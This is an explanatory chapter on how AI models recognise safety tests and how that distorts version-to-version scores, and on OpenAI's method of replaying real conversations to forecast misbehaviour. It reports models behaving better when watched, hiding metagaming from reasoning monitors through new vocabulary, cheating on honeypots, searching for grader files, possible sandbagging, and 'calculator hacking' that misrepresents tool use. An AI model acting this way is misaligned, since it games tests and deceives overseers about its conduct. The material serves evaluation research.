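Even a large suite that covers the right failures and draws out everything the model can do can measure only how the model behaves in tests. If a new version recognises more of the suite as a test than the old one did, their scores can differ for that reason alone. Testers therefore need to know how often each version recognises that it is being tested and how much that changes its behaviour.

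### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half of them tests, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, while two human reviewers scored 0.81.

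The models relied on cues such as formatting and artificial web pages, and some named the benchmark that a task came from. They could often tell the purpose of a test too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished safety tests from capability tests 84% of the time without a hint that it was looking at a test. But all the models guessed "test" too often, so a model that spots nearly every test may just be labelling everything a test.

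*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method for 12 more recent models. Its collection has 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The model reads each transcript and answers up to five either-or questions, and the share of "test" answers is its score for that transcript. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. In each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 here and 0.83 in the earlier study, so figures from different collections are not comparable.

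Li and colleagues also found that the usual way of asking is sensitive to the choice of questions. A set that worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered "test" to a question about where the transcript came from and almost never to one about its motivation.

The other fault is the choice of real conversations. Every model rated conversations written by Claude as more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and which model wrote the conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores. The effect remained even when the tested model rewrote up to the last nine messages. If a developer measures two versions against different collections of real conversations, a change in recognition could therefore come from the collections.

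Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test shows what it can recognise when someone raises the possibility. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The question also introduces the idea of a test. This doesn't affect AUROC if it raises every transcript's "test" score equally, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the transcripts, but an uneven increase could distort it.

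#### Reading the model's reasoning

To find out what a model notices unprompted, testers search its written reasoning for statements such as "This looks like a test of alignment". Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in some tests. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of such statements rose from 20% to 80% during training.

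These rates are lower limits, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Models that do not reason before answering write that they recognise a test less than 1% of the time. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such statements from most of the open models it surveyed, even in scenarios built to tempt an agent into misbehaviour. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as though it had recognised a test, with no sign of this in its reasoning.

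Some testers look for a broader pattern that OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how something outside the task will score or oversee the model. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can reason this way without deciding whether the situation is a test. For example, it may reason about whether hidden checks will run on its code and act on its conclusion.

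The researchers tracked metagaming through part of the training of OpenAI's o3, during a stage meant to improve its abilities and before any safety training. The share of runs in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming increased on both. The monitor that counts metagaming is a language model that reads the reasoning, and it has to be told what to look for. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was overseeing or scoring it, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot them. A monitor tuned to the old version's vocabulary could therefore miss metagaming in the new version.

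A fall in metagaming is also hard to interpret. In a test of whether an agent falsifies records to avoid a penalty, the metagaming rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that training stage and release, and the misbehaviour rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to keep the metagaming out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which.

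#### Looking inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can check its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, for signs that it recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this with six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations between the paired prompts gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is the position of its activations along that direction. Researchers call such a detector a probe.

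In every model, the probe at its best layer separated real chats from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7, though at some layers it did worse than guessing. A random direction did not separate them in the same way. This control does not show that the probe detects recognition of the test, because the test questions also differ from real chats in subject and style.

Heidari and colleagues then compared the probe with what the models wrote. GPT-5.4 read 3,000 responses from each model and graded any sign of awareness from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The prompts the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce a statement about testing. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe. So a developer could report that recognition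 rose or fell between versions depending on which measure it used.

Pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side made the four models that the researchers tried write more about testing, by 0.2 to 1.5 points out of 3. The direction therefore has some influence on what a model writes, though it predicts little about individual prompts.

In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from Anthropic's system card that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures exclude cases in which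 the model recognised the test but behaved as it would have anyway.

### How recognition distorts a comparison

Suppose two versions behave identically. Each misbehaves in 10% of the cases it does not recognise as tests and in 1% of those it does. The old version recognises 20% of the suite, and the new one recognises 80%. The measured failure rates are

old: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

new: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

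If neither version mistakes real use for a test, both will misbehave in 10% of cases after release, even though the score makes the new version appear to misbehave about a third as often as the old one.

In general, let u be the failure rate in unrecognised cases, k the rate in recognised cases and r the share of the suite that the model recognises. The measured rate is

u − r(u − k)

so if u and k stay the same, the score changes by −(r_new − r_old)(u − k). In the example that is −0.6 × 9 points, or −5.4 points. On 2,000 tasks, the old version would fail about 164 and the new one about 56, a difference far too large for chance.

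The same effect can hide a real worsening.

| | Failure rate when unrecognised | Failure rate when recognised | Share of suite recognised | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 1% | 20% | 8.2% |
| New version, behaviour unchanged | 10% | 1% | 80% | 2.8% |
| New version, twice as bad in use | 20% | 1% | 80% | 4.8% |
| New version, 3.7 times as bad in use | 37% | 1% | 80% | 8.2% |

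With these figures, a gate that blocks only a rise in the measured rate would let through anything up to the last row.

Recognition can also bias the score the other way. If both versions failed in 10% of unrecognised cases and 30% of recognised ones, the same rise in recognition would increase the measured failure rate from 14% to 26%. The gate would then block the new version even though it was no more likely to fail in either kind of case.

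Comparing the versions only on the cases they did not recognise as tests removes the false improvement if the labels are perfect. In the first example, both versions fail in 10% of those cases. But suppose the developer uses the written reasoning to label the cases, and each version mentions the test in only half the cases it recognises. After excluding the cases where the test is mentioned, the developer would find a failure rate of 9% for the old version and 4% for the new one, so most of the false improvement remains. Recognised cases may also differ from the rest in other ways; for example, a crude trap is easy to recognise and may also be easy to resist.

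Something like this may have happened with a recent release, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statements that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. If recognising a test makes these models behave better, equal scores mean that the newer one behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test. The scores would instead hide an improvement if recognition makes the models behave worse. Determining which is true requires separate evidence about how recognition affects their behaviour.

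### What recognition does to behaviour

The best-known evidence that models look safer when they recognise a test comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI. In September 2025, they published an attempt to train o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions such as lying, withholding information and deliberately underperforming. The training taught the models to reason about a written set of rules against such behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers tested the trained models in more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

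The trained models also stated more often that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these statements from the models' reasoning and decreased when they added such statements. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by an Apollo researcher, reports the same result and describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" during a test. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the models recognising the tests.

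The size of that part is uncertain. If training had left o3's behaviour in unrecognised cases as bad as before, at 13% or more, the trained model would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests to produce a measured rate of 0.4%. That is a high share, so an improvement in the underlying behaviour seems likelier to explain at least part of the drop. But models can recognise tests without saying so in their reasoning, so nobody can rule out such a high share from the reasoning alone.

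#### Models that did worse in the test

A later OpenAI study found a bias in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. The test checks whether an agent respects a warning it encounters during a long task, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

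In the test, the models stated that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than recognising that it was a test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it to be about resisting prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will presumably treat ignoring it as correct. The models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong objective most often.

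Those success rates could reflect differences between the cases, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct objective raised the rate substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered the rate. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases and the real cases match only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. The test was still somewhat useful for ranking the models.

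Hsu and Arnesen's rates of stated recognition in real use are far above those that Schoen and Nitishinskaya found. In the latter's samples, a manual check confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT responses. The difference is probably mostly due to how cases were selected, because Hsu and Arnesen looked only at situations that resembled a safety test. Models may therefore suspect a test most often where safe behaviour matters, so it is too simple to assume that they never suspect one in real use.

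Two other studies support the idea that the inferred objective matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined statements about testing that the open model Qwen3-32B wrote in response to adversarial requests, and sorted them by what the model wrote was being tested. When the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. An ordinary tally would count both kinds of statement as evaluation awareness.

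The second is an August 2026 Anthropic study by Qi and colleagues, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. The researchers trained a version of Claude Opus on the most flawed graded tasks they could find, which rewarded cheating. On alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. It agreed to help when the researchers added a prompt saying it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. Recognising that it was being graded made this model misbehave, though the researchers had built it to be an extreme case.

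#### Effects that differ between versions

A small test posted on LessWrong in November 2026 suggests that the effect can change within a single update. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

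The author calls the findings very tentative. The work took a couple of days. To save money, the author tested only one added line, the one that had seemed most telling in an earlier experiment. That line is also unlike anything a model would normally read. The post's original title called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", and the author changed it after a reader's comment.

In the post's other results, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across the author's unfinished benchmark of honeypots, while the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a coding task that had exploitable flaws but was not a honeypot. The author's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, a regression suite made of honeypots would show misbehaviour falling by about two thirds, even though most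 of the change was in how the model treats honeypots.

In other cases, recognition has made little difference. The line about the benchmark barely affected Fable 5.1, and telling OpenAI's agents they were being evaluated had no significant effect. In one scenario that Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed, o3 had the opportunity to misrepresent its earlier survey answers to a safety board. It reasoned increasingly about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began. These results don't show that recognition is harmless, because telling a model about a test may have less effect than letting it work out the test's purpose on its own.

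Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The increase ranged from about 5 percentage points for the least sensitive model to about 50 for the most sensitive. It also depended on which value the rule set aside, though the researchers worded each rule differently and could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording. The models were mostly older ones, and monitoring is not the same as testing, but the spread suggests that a developer can't use the effect measured on one model or test to correct results from another.

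### Remedies and their weaknesses

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys the options, which are to make tests resemble real use, limit what models learn about testing during training, and suppress the recognition itself. The second option is incomplete because, during the stage of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, statements about alignment tests became ten times as common without any training on alignment tests. Removing material about such tests would not have prevented that increase.

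#### More realistic tests

OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may easily identify a test environment that seemed realistic to the last, because more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look planted. A suite that stays fixed for years will therefore tend to become more recognisable, and the distortion in the worked example will grow. If the developer replaces the scenarios, it has to run the old model version on the new ones too.

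*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that recognition depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario looked, so improving surface detail may not help. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated recognition, even in capable models. This is an easy fix, but it only works for tests that contain such instructions.

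Tests built from real usage are somewhat harder for models to recognise. Anthropic has begun to base test scenarios on transcripts of its own internal use, with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI goes further by replaying real conversations, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models take these replays for tests about as often as they take live traffic for tests.

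Even a model that believes a test is real use may behave differently after release. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a test in which a model designs a company's security from scratch and believes the job is real. If the model's actual job is a different kind of security work, the test result may not apply. Because this failure does not depend on the model recognising the test, a low recognition rate does not rule it out.

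#### Suppressing the internal signal

Testers with access to the weights can subtract the direction that a probe associates with being tested, or push activations towards the "real user" side, and run the suite again. If the failure rate rises, the original score probably overstated the model's safety. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's, in which changing such signals altered safety-relevant behaviour. A developer could test both versions with and without these changes to estimate how much recognising the test affects each version's score.

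This depends on having found the right signal, and the weak link between probes and statements in the six-model study gives reason to doubt that. The intervention can also damage the model. At some settings, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses, which a careless grader would count as free of misbehaviour. Pushing the activations by the same amount in a random direction would show how much of any change comes from the disturbance alone.

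A direction found in one version also may not fit the next. Heidari and colleagues examined the Olmo models at several stages of training and found that the direction changed considerably between the base model and the first round of further training, but hardly at all in later rounds. The old direction may therefore still work after a light update, but a newly trained model needs a new one. Suppression also doesn't distinguish between kinds of recognition. If a model behaves well because it suspects a safety test and badly because it suspects a capability test, suppressing both suspicions could leave the score unchanged and falsely suggest that recognition made no difference.

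Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that trying to train away a model's recognition of tests, by penalising signs of it in the model's reasoning or in probe readings, may teach the model to avoid detection instead. The measured recognition rate would then fall, but it would be a less reliable measure of how often the model recognises tests.

#### Reporting recognition beside every score

Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of test recognition with every safety result, and Needham and colleagues had earlier proposed making it a separate metric. A regression test report should include this figure for both versions, using the same measure on the same cases. If recognition has risen, the developer cannot treat a better score as evidence of safer behaviour until it has ruled out the rise in recognition as the cause.

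A recognition rate does not show whether the score is too high or too low. That is cheema's complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card, which gives the share of transcripts in which recognition shaped a choice but little or no estimate of whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment shows one way to find out. The developer can run the same cases while telling the model nothing extra, telling it that they are a test, and telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one. The developer can also record which objective the model inferred in each run without added information. OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between this kind of test and real use.

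Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect, and that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in the report that this could make behavioural tests weaker evidence of alignment. Anthropic also considers that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. It plans to keep making its tests more realistic and to maintain other lines of argument alongside them.

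The measured failure rate and the recognition rate together give an upper limit on the failure rate in cases the model did not recognise as tests. If every failure came from those cases, their failure rate would be the measured rate divided by the unrecognised share. With a measured rate of 2.8% and 80% recognition, it could be as high as 2.8%/0.2, or 14%, before any allowance for chance.

When a model passes every prompt, only the prompts it didn't recognise as tests count towards the sample size. If it passes 2,000 prompts but recognised 80% of them, the rule of three applies to the other 400, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.15% to 0.75%. When OpenAI's researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it identified standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. A model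 may notice less often when nobody asks. But if it recognised 98.9% of the 2,000 prompts, only 22 would count, and the upper limit on its failure rate for unrecognised prompts would be 13%.

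## Replaying real conversations through the new version

A developer with millions of users can test a new version on conversations those users have already had with the old one. It deletes the old version's last response from a conversation and has the new version write a replacement. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI explain the method and compare its forecasts with what users encountered after release.

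### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old version. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and discards the rest.
2. The candidate version reads the prefix and writes the next response, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
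4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading prompt for each and counts how many responses the grader flags. The share of flagged responses is the forecast failure rate.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new version and compares the results with the forecast.

Because the sample is random, a request that users make once in 10,000 messages will make up about one in 10,000 of the prefixes, even if the developer never thought of it. By April 2025, for example, a sample would have included the requests for personal advice that people had begun to send ChatGPT. Coverage then depends on the size of the sample and on whether the auditor and graders notice what is in it. A replay of the GPT-4o update would have contained plenty of flattery, but a person or an automated grader would still have had to count it as a failure.

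Real prefixes also contain few signs of a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, which recognised nearly every traditional test when asked, judged only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays to be tests. But GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had written itself. Before a release, the candidate continues conversations written by its predecessor, and Li and colleagues found that a conversation's author affects how test-like it seems to a model.

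Most users are not trying to get dangerous help, so a low rate of harmful answers in replayed conversations is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could elicit from the new version.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. GPT-5 graded the responses.

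The researchers made the forecasts for the earlier releases in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

#### Which way the rates moved

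The researchers compared replay with the hard prompts in OpenAI's system cards, which come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. For disallowed-content behaviours whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between versions, replay correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts.

Those percentages represent 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Only one method was right in five cases, and each time it was replay. If the methods were equally good, a five-to-none split in either direction would occur about one time in 16. Three of the five cases concerned extremist content, for which the hard prompts produced no failures from either version and so gave no direction.

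Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where little changed, replay was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. Replay still did better, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline figures.

#### How large the rates were

The table gives six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged responses per 100,000.

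| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

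False claims about tools more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. A developer who assumed nothing would change would have missed this increase. But the last three behaviours all became more common when they were forecast to become less common. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a form of deception about web searches, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

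Williams and colleagues registered the main hypothesis that replay would forecast rates better than assuming they would stay the same. The result did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours. These included eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but only three of the nine steadier ones. The researchers attribute this difference to a fixed bias in the replay software, which matters most when little has changed.

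The reported correlation between forecast and actual rates is 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from three releases. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every version, so forecasts can correlate strongly with actual rates without predicting how those rates changed. The correlation with GPT-5.4's actual rates, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

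Replay did better against rate estimates based on the hard prompts, giving the better forecast for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). However, the researchers had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not count this result as confirmatory. With the forecasts registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

#### Where the errors came from

The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 to find the source of the errors. Since the model and the users were the same, any difference from its real failure rates had to come from the replay set-up or from chance. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating responses with different software from the live product. They have since fixed this.

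A developer can reduce the effect of such faults by replaying the same prefixes through both versions. If the set-up reproduces only a tenth of some misbehaviour, a rise from 30 to 60 cases per 100,000 will appear as a rise from 3 to 6. The absolute rates are wrong, but the rate still doubles, though detecting the change takes a larger sample. The comparison works only if the set-up affects both versions equally.

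OpenAI made this comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, replaying GPT-5.5 conversations through both models. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. At 10 million responses a day, the rise would mean about 2,000 more violations daily. OpenAI concluded that the rate was still low and did not materially change the model's overall risk. It tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so either change could be due to chance.

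The set-up had improved by then, with a median error of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. But OpenAI had changed the software too much to fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the outcomes, so the fifth step failed for that release. OpenAI says it will prioritise making this comparison possible in future system cards.

### The calculator disguised as a search

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

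Probably no one would have written a test for this habit in advance. Searching old conversations would not have revealed it either, because GPT-5 had written the responses and did not have the habit. It appeared when GPT-5.1 wrote the next response in those conversations. Williams and colleagues say their automated audit of the replay would have found it before release.

The researchers ran that audit afterwards, and calculator hacking was easy to find because it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. It was also the only new kind of misalignment they identified in the ChatGPT traffic, so the audit has only one success. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, so the release provided no further test of whether replay can find new problems.

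The researchers calculated that their sample could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least one response in 35,000, assuming there were at most ten such kinds and the auditor notices any that appears at least ten times. If a model gives 10 million responses a day, a slightly rarer kind could still appear 280 times a day.

Replay can also miss unknown failures because it ends with the new version's response, before the user can react. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for real conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then decide whether the model had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the model's code deleted whole rows of data. The fault became clear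 only when the user ran the code and complained. An auditor who saw only the response, as in a replay, might well have passed that macro.

### When most flags are false

Even a good grader can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a developer replays 1 million conversations and the new version fails in ten of them. The grader catches 80% of failures (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable responses (its false-positive rate). It will flag eight real failures and about 1,000 acceptable responses, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

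If π is the true failure rate, R the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

The same grader's flags would be correct 89% of the time if failures affected 1% of responses, but only 0.8% of the time if they affected ten in a million.

Treating the flags as a forecast would overstate the failure rate about 100-fold. The developer would also miss a doubling of the failure rate. If the next version fails in 20 conversations instead of ten, the expected number of flags rises only from about 1,008 to 1,016, and two such counts typically differ by about 45 by chance alone.

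In principle, the developer can correct for the grader's errors:

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (R − f)

But the correction requires a very precise value for f. If the developer believes f is 0.1% but it is really 0.11%, there will be 100 unexpected false flags, and the corrected estimate will be about 135 failures per million instead of ten.

Checking the flagged responses by hand works better. At three minutes each, 1,008 responses take about 50 hours. If a second grader had the same error rates but its mistakes were unrelated to the first grader's, it would narrow these to about six real failures and one false alarm. But if both graders are the same language model with different prompts, they will tend to misjudge the same responses, so more false alarms would remain. Neither check would find the two failures the first grader missed.

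Another option is to grade only the responses most likely to contain failures. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select data worth evaluating. If a classifier picked out 10,000 of the million responses, including eight of the ten failures, the example's grader would correctly flag about six failures and wrongly flag about ten other responses. The developer would miss failures outside the selection unless it also graded a random sample of the rest.

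For most behaviours, the graders in OpenAI's study must have had much lower false-positive rates than the grader in the example. A grader with a rate of 0.1% would flag about 100 responses per 100,000 even if the model never failed, but 15 of the 20 behaviours were flagged less often than that in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Extremist content had 4.6 flags per 100,000, so its false-positive rate could not have been much above 0.0046%. The flag rates do not show how many of those flags were correct, and OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

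Comparing the forecast with the outcome does not show whether the grader is accurate, because both are based on the same grader's flags. If the grader misses some kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. The comparison tests whether replay predicts the number of flags, so the developer has to check separately how well flags correspond to failures.

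### Replaying agent tasks

Continuing a chat requires only its text, but an agent's next action depends on files, programs and network services that have changed since the original session. Rebuilding all of them is often impossible. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 continue them. When GPT-5.5 called a tool, GPT-5.4 wrote the response. To make the responses realistic, the researchers gave this simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. The simulator could run many commands on the copied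 code and return the actual output.

To measure realism, they showed a judge model the start of a session with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so a more capable candidate model might detect inconsistencies that the judge missed.

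When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were similar to those in real use. The simulation forecast more misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 in most categories. The record of the original session becomes less useful when a new version takes a very different path, so the simulation is least reliable for the versions that have changed most.

Simulated tools can also reveal the test if their responses are inconsistent, as OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026. But realistic tool responses can also lead models to mention tests. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* points out that models do this when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real and simulated sessions. The commenter thinks this is why models mention tests less in replays without simulated tools than in real use. If so, the recognition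 rate in those replays is low partly because they leave out such problems, which real users encounter.

OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. Graders that read the reasoning could therefore flag Astra less often for the same conduct. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the improvement is probably real, but the halving may overstate it.

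### Replays by outsiders

Nobody outside a company can replay its private conversations, and the published checks of deployment simulation come from OpenAI staff. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of real chats from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these chats and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

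Predictions from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private conversations but still informative. For the three models in the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying the chats also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although the chats were well over a year older than the model.

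Replaying old chats is a poor substitute for testing a new version on agent work. For six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain. The uncertainty may appear only in the reasoning.

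Sheahan and Carroll then had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults such as hallucination may drive both rankings. They warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with another OpenAI model barely changed the order, but this doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

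### What old conversations leave out

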